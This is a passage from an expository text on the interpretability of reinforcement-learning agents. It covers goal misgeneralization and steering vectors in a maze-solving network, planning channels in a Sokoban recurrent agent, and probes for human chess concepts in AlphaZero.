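The CoinRun results support only part of the argument. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. An agent that runs to the right may have learned a habit without having an internal objective. An agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban provides better evidence of search inside a network.

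Researchers can check claims about a small agent's goal because its designers wrote the reward function. The designers know the intended goal and can build levels that separate it from any alternative they can think of. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze in which the cheese lies on a dish. While the two share a square, the shortest path to one is the shortest path to the other, so the mouse's route doesn't show which it is pursuing. Once the designers move the cheese off the dish, its route shows which one, unless walls cut the cheese off and every policy earns zero reward. Levels like these can disprove a researcher's claim to have found the mouse's goal in its activations.

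### Where the mouse goes

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. They then trained 15 networks, placing the cheese at random within the top-right $n \times n$ region of the maze, for $n$ from 1 to 15. The mice found cheese in other places more often as the region grew, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large.

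In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to find goals inside the network with $n = 5$. They had first described the work in a post with the same title (2023). The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. It receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze, has no memory, and chooses between four moves and staying put. It was trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese.

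Mini and colleagues first studied the mouse's behaviour. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate at a point they call the decision square. They ran the mouse in 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square or with cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always guessing that it would succeed gives the same accuracy. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the top-right corner, and when it was far from the decision square, either in steps or in a straight line. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

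The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because only the number of steps should matter to an agent that maximises discounted reward. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby prompts the agent to pursue it. The straight-line effect is the least certain of the three. The distances are strongly correlated, and when Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for the 13 networks with $n$ from 3 to 15, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three networks and had the opposite sign in one. The other two coefficients were negative in all 13.

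The mouse's errors also differ from those of the CoinRun agent. In training, running to the right always led to the coin, but going to the corner did not always lead to the cheese, which could be on any free square of the 5-by-5 region. So the mouse must have learned something about the cheese as well as a tendency to go to the corner, and in some mazes it ends up at neither. In the post, the team describe this as several goals that different situations activate. They had expected it from shard theory, which holds that training produces many such context-dependent motives instead of one fixed objective. The statistics fit that account, but they would also fit a single rule that weighs distances against each other.

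### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it. Channel 55 was the clearest. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less likely to go for the cheese and seemed to change nothing else.

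If the 11 channels carry only the cheese's location, the rest of the maze should not affect them. Mini and colleagues tested this with a form of activation patching, replacing the activations of all 11 channels with those from a maze that had different walls but the cheese in the same place. They then did the same with mazes whose cheese was elsewhere. Across 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese locations matched and in 40% when they did not.

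The difference is good evidence that these channels influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's location. But if they carried only that location, the 11% would have been close to zero, so they must carry something else too. A second measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, replacement changed the action probabilities by 0.88% with matching cheese and 1.26% with cheese in random places. For 11 other channels, chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The average includes many squares where the cheese hardly affects the best move, so it may hide a few large changes.

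### Steering with a single activation

Mini and colleagues then wrote a false location into channel 55. They picked a square in the maze, found the matching point on the channel's grid, set that one activation to +5.5 and let the rest of the forward pass run as usual. The mouse often went to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for each target square $s_t$:

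$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i|s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

The actions $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the steps of the shortest path, and the root keeps long paths from scoring low just for their length. If the mouse takes the steps of a three-step path with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is the cube root of 0.243, or 0.62. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score over all squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a weaker edit to all 11 channels. These scores are per-step averages, not success rates. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target without a wrong turn or a pause, although a mouse that wanders may still get there.

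Steering works less well the farther the target is from the route between the mouse's starting point, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner. One team member's off-the-cuff estimate was that, in the largest mazes, the edits would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom right. When the team copied in the 11 channels from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway. Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must also track cheese in other ways.

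### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse by adding and subtracting vectors at the same layer, which requires no knowledge of individual channels. Their cheese vector is the activations for a maze with cheese minus the activations for the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square in both.

The post illustrates this with a layer of two activations. If they are (1, 3) at the starting square with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the activations are (2, 5) after the mouse has moved, subtracting the vector changes them to (1, 4), and the network chooses its action from those. At the starting square, the subtraction gives exactly (0, 2), the activations for a maze without cheese, so it would be unsurprising if the mouse ignored the cheese there. At other squares, the subtraction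 may not have the same effect.

In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Random vectors of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent instead. But adding the cheese vector had no effect. If the vector represented how strongly the mouse was attracted to cheese, adding it should have increased the attraction, unless the attraction was already at its maximum. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Both results suggest that subtraction mostly hides the cheese at one location. The edited mouse behaved exactly as if there were no cheese in some mazes, but not in others.

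To compute the top-right vector, Mini and colleagues edited a maze so that a path reached its top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Turner, who supervised the project, and others applied similar vectors to language models in the same year.

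### A goal or a belief?

The team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader of the post objected that the channel might instead encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change that belief, and a mouse with a false belief would go to the wrong place even if its goal stayed the same.

The team replied that a motivation has to consist of parts that are not themselves motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse to a location, which depends on where the cheese is if there is any. A signal for the cheese's location is part of that computation, so changing the signal changes the motivation. The team also replied that the channels seem to have different effects. Editing channel 88 worked much like editing channel 55, while channel 42 influenced the mouse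 only in certain parts of the maze. On this view, each channel triggers a slightly different cheese-seeking computation under different conditions.

The objector accepted that motivations reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans could respond to a false belief in many ways. Changing its values would be more dependable, if some part of the network encoded them. The team agreed, and replied that they were more interested in how training forms motivations than in this kind of control.

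The dispute is partly about words, but the two readings lead to different predictions for an agent that sometimes has to avoid cheese. Suppose researchers trained a mouse in mazes where cheese earned a reward of +10 on a white floor and −10 on a grey one. A channel that encoded only the cheese's location would mark it on both floors, and writing in a false location would attract the mouse on white and repel it on grey. A channel that encoded a goal would mark the cheese only on white, and a false mark would attract the mouse on either floor. This test can't be run on the existing mouse because cheese was always good in its training. An easier check would be to compare channel 55 in mazes where the mouse goes for the cheese with mazes where it passes it by, since a location signal should be equally strong in both.

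The current evidence fits a location signal better. The mouse sometimes ignores a false location in channel 55, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so something else must help determine whether the mouse acts on the signal.

### Channels that point the way

Later work on the same network looked for that decision in the last convolutional layer, whose output goes to the fully connected layers that choose the action. It started with two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the path to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. When the cheese is in the training region, high total activation in this channel almost always means the path to the cheese leads up. Channel 73 does the same for "right", and several other channels seem to represent other directions or combinations of directions.

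When the cheese is outside the training region, these channels often point to the corner instead. In mazes where channel 73 was highly active at the decision square, the mouse went right 98% of the time, whether or not the cheese was in the training region. Going right always led to the cheese when it was in that region, but when it was outside, going right led to the cheese in only about a third of cases and to the corner in the rest. The final layers seem to respond to the channel the same way in both kinds of maze, so the error is already present in the signal they receive.

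Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that it affects behaviour. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse found it 52% of the time without the channel and 40% with it. This result is weaker evidence about the cause of the misgeneralization, because a mouse that starts at the bottom left rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so removing almost any push upwards would help. The reason the channels point to the corner remains unexplained. One guess is that the mouse learned to go to the corner early in training and to find the cheese later, without entirely losing the first habit.

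### Goals learned in sequence

Goals do persist in this way when researchers train an agent on one goal and then another. Brown and Young (2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*) trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal, and another 96 learned a second goal after the first. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

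The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although these no longer earned a reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the preference for that feature and produced a weaker preference for the new one. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond strengthened the preference for red, but produced a much weaker preference for crosses than training on the red cross alone.

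Brown and Young explain this with a model in which the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. If $\phi$ lists the features of the current goal, training moves the latent variables from $w_0$ to

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^\top \phi\rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi$$

Here $1/\tau$ is the value that the goal object reaches by the end of training ($\tau$ is now a constant, not a trajectory), and the matrix $S$ lets some features gain value faster than others and affect one another. In the simplest case, $S$ has no effect, $1/\tau$ is 1 and all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond 0.5 each. If the agent is next trained on a red cross, that object is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only the remaining 0.5, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 0.75, cross at 0.25 and diamond still at 0.5.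 An agent trained only on the red cross would have 0.5 for both red and cross.

The model predicted the favoured object in about 88% of pairs, with $S$ and the other constants fitted to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. A version that used only the last goal was correct for 77%. A version that left out the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter less than which goals the training included. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network.

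Shape usually had more influence than colour, which seems to contradict an earlier result. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The particular features may explain the difference. In Brown and Young's mazes, an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects. The maze can also distort such comparisons. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, where even an agent that moves at random usually reaches an object in time. It therefore reports each agent's capability alongside its preference.

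Brown and Young's latent variables summarise behaviour and need not exist inside the network. Their agents would still suit the methods that Mini and colleagues used on a single maze-solving agent. In the agent trained on the blue diamond and then the red cross, one could look for channels that track diamonds, set them to zero, and see whether the old preference disappears while the agent still finds crosses.

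## A Sokoban agent that forms plans in its recurrent state

Unlike the mouse in the maze, which can always turn back, a Sokoban player can make permanent mistakes. The player moves around a small warehouse and has to get boxes onto targets, but can only push the boxes, not pull them. A box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against the outer wall can only slide along it. If there is no free target along that wall, the player can no longer finish the level. Researchers use Sokoban to test planning programs because one push can make a level unsolvable many moves before the end.

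Most of the work described here uses Boxoban, a collection of levels that DeepMind released. Each level is a ten-by-ten grid, including the outer wall, with four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The medium and hard levels are those that earlier agents failed to solve in ten attempts.

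### The DRC network

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network to play Sokoban. They used ordinary actor-critic training, with no model of the game and no search procedure. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores and passes on. In a ConvLSTM, the stored state is a stack of grids in the shape of the board, and each square's update draws mainly on the three-by-three block of squares around it.

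The version that later researchers studied most, DRC(3,3), has three ConvLSTM layers and runs all three of them three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. If $f$ is one pass through the three layers, $i_t$ is the encoded image of the board and $s_{t-1}$ is the state left over from the previous move, the new state is

$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

The network therefore performs nine layers of computation to choose each move, and it can continue unfinished computation when choosing the next move. Each layer has 32 channels. A small fully connected network converts the last layer's output into move probabilities and a value.

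### Signs of planning in behaviour

Guez and colleagues proposed using an agent's behaviour to judge whether it plans. They looked for three properties: the agent should cope with a vast number of new arrangements, learn from relatively few examples, and make good use of extra time. Many definitions of planning instead require an agent to consult a model of its environment, which would rule out a model-free agent from the start. Guez and colleagues objected that such definitions depend on the mechanism and ignore its effect, and asked whether one should deny that a network plans if it has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly.

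DRC(3,3) did well on all of them. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of unseen levels from the easiest set, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent with an explicit model of the environment. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%. When trained on just 10,000 levels, it did 6.5% worse on new levels than on those it had trained on, while a smaller version with one layer and one tick did 33.5% worse. Guez and colleagues also made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. This raised its success on medium levels by about 5%, but did not help an LSTM without the board-shaped memory.

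The last result is the hardest to explain as a trained reaction, because the board does not change while the agent waits. But the result doesn't show what the network does during the wait. Its state might need a few steps to settle before its trained reactions work properly.

### Probing for future moves

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of their own DRC(3,3) agent. Their definition of planning, which is close to the one given earlier for chess, requires that the agent forms plans, that it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does.

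They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square and trained probes for two concepts. The first, agent approach direction, is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square. The second, box push direction, is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square. Each has five labels: up, down, left, right and never. Unlike "the king is in check", these labels describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended.

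The main probe used the 32 activations of one layer at one square, so it had only 160 weights. Since the correct label for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues averaged the probes' scores over the five labels so that a probe could not do well by always predicting "never". The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the raw board. Giving them the surrounding three-by-three patch greatly improved their scores on the raw board but barely improved them on the activations. The state at a single square therefore contains what the network has computed about that square's future, including information from elsewhere on the board.

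The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop over successive ticks. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing the box that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box, and over the following ticks the arrows switched to a longer route. In other levels, two routes led to the same target before one switched to a different target.

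Bush and colleagues designed many of these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does it. They also made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the probes predicted the agent's later behaviour more accurately, as expected if the network was still computing its plan.

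The network formed routes between boxes and targets even in levels with no agent, which were absent from its training. The routes later disappeared in some of these levels, for reasons that remain unexplained.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these arrows, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In half of the levels, these were routes for the agent to walk to the boxes, and in the other half, they were routes for pushing one box to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. Each probe has a weight vector for each label. The researchers added the "never" vector to the network's state at squares on the short route, and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction that led along it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

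| Layer edited | Walking route | Walking route, random vectors | Box route | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each kind had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The random vectors were about as long as the probes' vectors, and their results varied widely from one set to the next. They sometimes made the network abandon the short route, but the probes' vectors did so much more reliably. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, editing only the first square of the long route made the arrows along the rest of it appear too, so the network had apparently built a new plan around the edit.

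They also tested the agent every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read the two concepts, the more additional medium levels the agent solved when given five steps of standing still. This correlation is weaker evidence than the edits because many things improve together during training.

### Pacing before the first push

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC(3,3) agent for two billion steps and tested similar probes on hard levels. Their box probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Edits were less reliable on these levels. Attempts to redirect a box worked 49.3% of the time, averaged over the possible directions. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three other directions worked without creating an obvious dead end. For the agent's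 own movements, the corresponding figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. Bush and colleagues had much better results with walking routes, but they edited several squares at once on simple levels where an alternative route was already available.

The agent also had a curious habit. It sometimes walked in a circle and returned to where it had started without touching a box, although every step cost it reward. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that it was gaining time to think, and they found several kinds of evidence for this:

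- Most of the circles began in the first five steps of a level. Making the agent stand still for six steps beforehand eliminated about 75% of these early circles.
- The box probe's predictions were worse than usual when a circle began, and they improved about 60% faster during circles than at comparable moments in other episodes.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
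- They trained new agents that could stand still at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper it was to stand still, the more often these agents did so, while the total time they spent on circles and standing still stayed about the same.

The replacement test is especially convincing because it removes the walking but keeps the extra time. It also suggests that the extra time keeps the agent from pushing boxes too early. In levels that the agent solved only with six extra steps, it otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which risked making the level unsolvable. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post that summarises the work, describes the network as greedy by default and says that thinking time corrects this.

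### Path channels

A probe combines many channels, so it can pick up some that only correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state by eye and found that many represent a single direction. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square.

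They call 59 of the channels path channels, because these hold the plan. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information. The last column of the table gives the share of 10,000 moves in which editing a group of channels could change the agent's action.

| Group | Channels | What they record | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.3% |
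| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Mixtures of several directions | – |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, at every square | 99.7% |
| Entities | 8 | Mainly targets, some boxes and the agent | – |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | – |

Edits to the box and agent movement channels together succeeded 88.1% of the time. The two next-action groups score highest, as expected, because they pass the chosen move to the output. The box movement figure is more informative about planning, and it is only slightly above the 82.5% for the box probe, the earlier paper's best case. The agent movement figure rose much more, from 20.7% to 53.2%. It would probably have been higher if the test had left out moves that push a box, because these channels matter only when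 the agent is not pushing one.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the division into two groups by erasing what each group had stored from earlier steps while letting it recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. The path channels therefore hold most of the memory the agent needs for these levels.

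Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 ahead. This separation lets a plan drawn on a map include two pushes in different directions across the same square. If one box has to be pushed right across a square and another has to be pushed down across it later, the short-term channels hold the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. Once the first box has passed, the second push moves into the short-term channels.

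### How a path grows and shrinks

Because each path channel has a known direction, the weights between channels can be interpreted. A convolutional layer applies the same small block of weights, called a kernel, around every square. Some kernels detect boxes and targets in the image and activate the path channels at the squares next to them. Others, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Separate turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a path straight ahead, so a path normally turns only when it can't continue straight.

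Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels that extend a path spread these negative values back along it, and the path shrinks. A toy example with invented weights shows how this works. A box stands on square A, at the entrance to a dead-end corridor. To its right are a free square B and a wall C. The "right" channel follows four rules:

- A gets 0.5 from the kernel that detects the box, plus the previous value of B.
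- B gets the sum of the previous values of A and C.
- Values at A and B cannot go above 1 or below −1.
- C starts at 0 and changes permanently to −2 once B has become positive.

The box could also be pushed down from A, and the "down" channel has a constant value of 0.4 there.

| Tick | Right at A | Right at B | Right at C (wall) | Stronger direction at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Right |
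| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 | Right |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | Down |

At tick 1 the path extends from A to B, and at tick 2 it reaches the wall. The negative value spreads to B at tick 3, since 1 − 2 = −1, and to A at tick 4, since 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Now "down" is the stronger direction, and a new path can grow from there. The path backs up because the kernel that reinforces a good path from its far end also weakens a bad one. A conventional search program would keep a list of the choices still to be tried, but nothing in this example does.

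In a 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues watched a path grow backward from a target, turn at one wall, then hit another. It retreated to an earlier junction, where a different path took over and reached the box. When they made the negative values at the second wall positive, the network kept a path that ran straight through the wall. They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9% of the time in short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses, such as the competition between paths, so backtracking explains those channels less completely.

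The short-term channels compete, with each direction inhibiting the others at the same square. To demonstrate this, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both paths stayed active. The inhibition developed early, after about 19 million of the two billion training steps.

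### Larger boards and other training runs

If this account is right, we should be able to use it to repair the network when it fails. Long paths fade because the kernels learned to extend paths on a 10-by-10 board. On a 40-by-40 level, the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the agent solved the level. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that value.) The network's usual output layers only accept the original board size, so a small probe chose the moves instead. The same change to the weights raised the size of the largest zigzag level the agent could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. Paths still faded on much larger levels.

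Four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from a different random start, also had short-term and long-term path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of inhibition between directions. The researchers did not repeat the whole analysis on these networks, and they labelled the channels with an automatic method that agreed only moderately with their own labels for the first network. Still, the similarities are too specific for the first network's structure to be an accident of one training run, at least for this architecture.

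### Does this count as planning?

The agent clearly meets two of the conditions that Bush and colleagues set. It forms plans, since its state contains routes that it will follow dozens of moves later, and the edits show that these routes influence its actions. However, the routes are not quite a complete sequence of actions. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, works on another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain when it switches.

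It is harder to judge whether the agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences, as a planner must. The extension kernels encode one kind of consequence, that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Negative values mark impossible pushes, and the network selects the path with the stronger activations. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore compare the activations to a value function.

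One of the paper's own experiments shows the limits of the comparison. The researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route, although every extra step costs reward. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally takes short routes because they connect first, and its activations do not seem to measure length. It evaluates whether a route can be completed rather than how much reward the route would earn.

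That meets Bush and colleagues' definition, because whether a box will reach its target is a predicted consequence. The network forms competing routes, eliminates those that fail and acts on the one that remains. Calling this search is more contentious. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They found no sign of several plans at the same time, a probe for each plan's value failed, and the benefit of thinking time did not depend on how many positions a standard search program had to examine.

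The later work on path channels answers the first objection by showing that two routes can be active at once. The second depends on whether the strength of a path counts as its value. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues say it does and present the network as an example of mesa-optimization. The evidence that the network plans internally is much better than the evidence that it has an objective of its own. Connecting boxes to targets could be a goal the network represents, or simply the effect of these kernels wherever there is a box and a target.

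The kernels also don't explain everything the probes revealed. Spreading a negative value back from a wall explains why a path leaves a dead end, but not obviously how the network recognised that pushing one box into a corridor would cut the agent off from another box, since no wall blocks the first box's route. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network switch plans for no apparent reason.

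Other architectures may solve the puzzle differently. The DRC's memory has the same shape as the board, which makes it easy to store a plan as arrows on squares. Its repeated ticks also suit a process that extends paths one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar plan in the smaller DRC with one layer and one tick, but it reached less far ahead. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a feedforward network with no memory between moves. They also report preliminary results from a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. Nobody has yet traced the weights of either agent in the same detail.

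## Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers could describe most of what they found in the Sokoban agent in terms of boxes, targets and directions. Describing chess takes a richer vocabulary, and players have developed one over centuries, with terms such as "pin", "passed pawn" and "king safety". A network that represents positions in similar terms would be much easier for people to understand.

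Researchers had already found human concepts in other networks, but those networks had learned from human data. An image classifier, for example, may represent mountains only because people labelled some of its training pictures "mountain". AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it cannot have copied its concepts from human games. With its network and search combined, it also plays better than any person, so it might well have learned to represent the game in a way that no person would recognise.

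### Turning chess knowledge into probes

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) treat each concept as a function that assigns a value to a position. For example, one function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many of their concepts from the hand-written evaluation function of Stockfish 8, including mobility, threats, king safety and the total score. They also wrote 116 of their own, mostly for specific patterns such as forks, pins and weak pawns.

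The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. McGrath and colleagues tested every version of the network on this same collection, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations (256 for each square). For every concept, block and saved stage of training, the researchers trained a separate linear probe $g$ to minimise

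$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(z_n) - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1$$

where $z_n$ stands for the activations on position $n$, $c_n$ is the concept's value there and $w$ is the probe's weights. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the activations.

Restricting probes to sparse weights matters even for material. An unrestricted linear probe could compute the difference in material from the raw board, but sparse probes could predict it well only after the network was trained, and they did better in deeper blocks. McGrath and colleagues infer that the trained network encodes the difference compactly. However, sparsity can also make a probe miss a concept that the network encodes. For example, if a channel marks the opponent's queen whenever it can be captured, a sparse probe might keep weights only for the squares where this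 happens most often and miss the other cases.

For concepts with a range of values, the score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (c_n - g(z_n))^2}{\sum_n (c_n - \bar c)^2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled the accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

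### What, when and where

McGrath and colleagues plotted each concept's score as a surface above a grid, with the training step along one side and the block along the other, and called these what-when-where plots. In the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), they point out that two edges of the grid, the raw input and an untrained network, serve as the usual controls.

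Stockfish's total score was hard to predict early in training, but the $r^2$ began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, exceeded 0.75 from the tenth block onwards at 64,000 steps, and levelled off at about 128,000 of the million steps. After about 100,000 steps, later blocks predicted Stockfish's material score less well than earlier ones. Prediction accuracy for the threats score also peaked in an early block and then fell. A study of the last layer alone would have missed this information. The network may use the information and then discard it, or it may convert it into a form that a linear probe cannot read.

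For many concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, after which they rose rapidly with depth and levelled off around the tenth block. A second training run gave very similar plots. Some concepts never became predictable, and a disproportionate number of these concerned pawns. The sparsity penalty may be partly responsible, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

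One of the custom concepts is whether the opponent could give mate immediately if it were their turn. The probes for it improved throughout the network, which McGrath and colleagues took as evidence of at least one move of look-ahead. Later experiments on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, tested directly whether such a network uses look-ahead to choose its move.

Some of the probes' largest errors apparently reflected a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the predicted total score was furthest from Stockfish's. Among these, White could capture Black's queen in all 12 positions where the prediction was too favourable to White. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so it is more useful for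 its network to take them into account.

### The order of learning

The plots show when information becomes available in the network, but not when it begins to matter for the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict the network's value output $v$ from the concepts themselves:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

Here $c$ is a list of concept values computed from the board, and the tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. When the list contained only the differences between the two sides' counts of each piece, after about 128,000 training steps the weights approached the piece values that beginners learn. With six Stockfish concepts in the list, material received weight first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility. Space received little weight, and only late in training.

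Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, judged the same period of training by looking at 100 games between each pair of successive versions before he saw any of the other results.

| Training steps | What the measurements show | What Kramnik saw in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 to 32,000 | Material begins to predict the value output | A solid grasp of material |
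| 32,000 to 64,000 | King safety, threats and mobility gain weight | Better understanding of king safety in unbalanced positions |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | Piece values settle near the usual ones | Better judgement of which attacks will succeed |

The agreement is reassuring because Kramnik's method has nothing in common with the regression. Still, the weights describe which concepts correlate with a high value estimate, and the concepts often correlate with each other. A player with safer pieces and more space tends to have more mobility, so a weight on mobility doesn't prove that the value head uses it.

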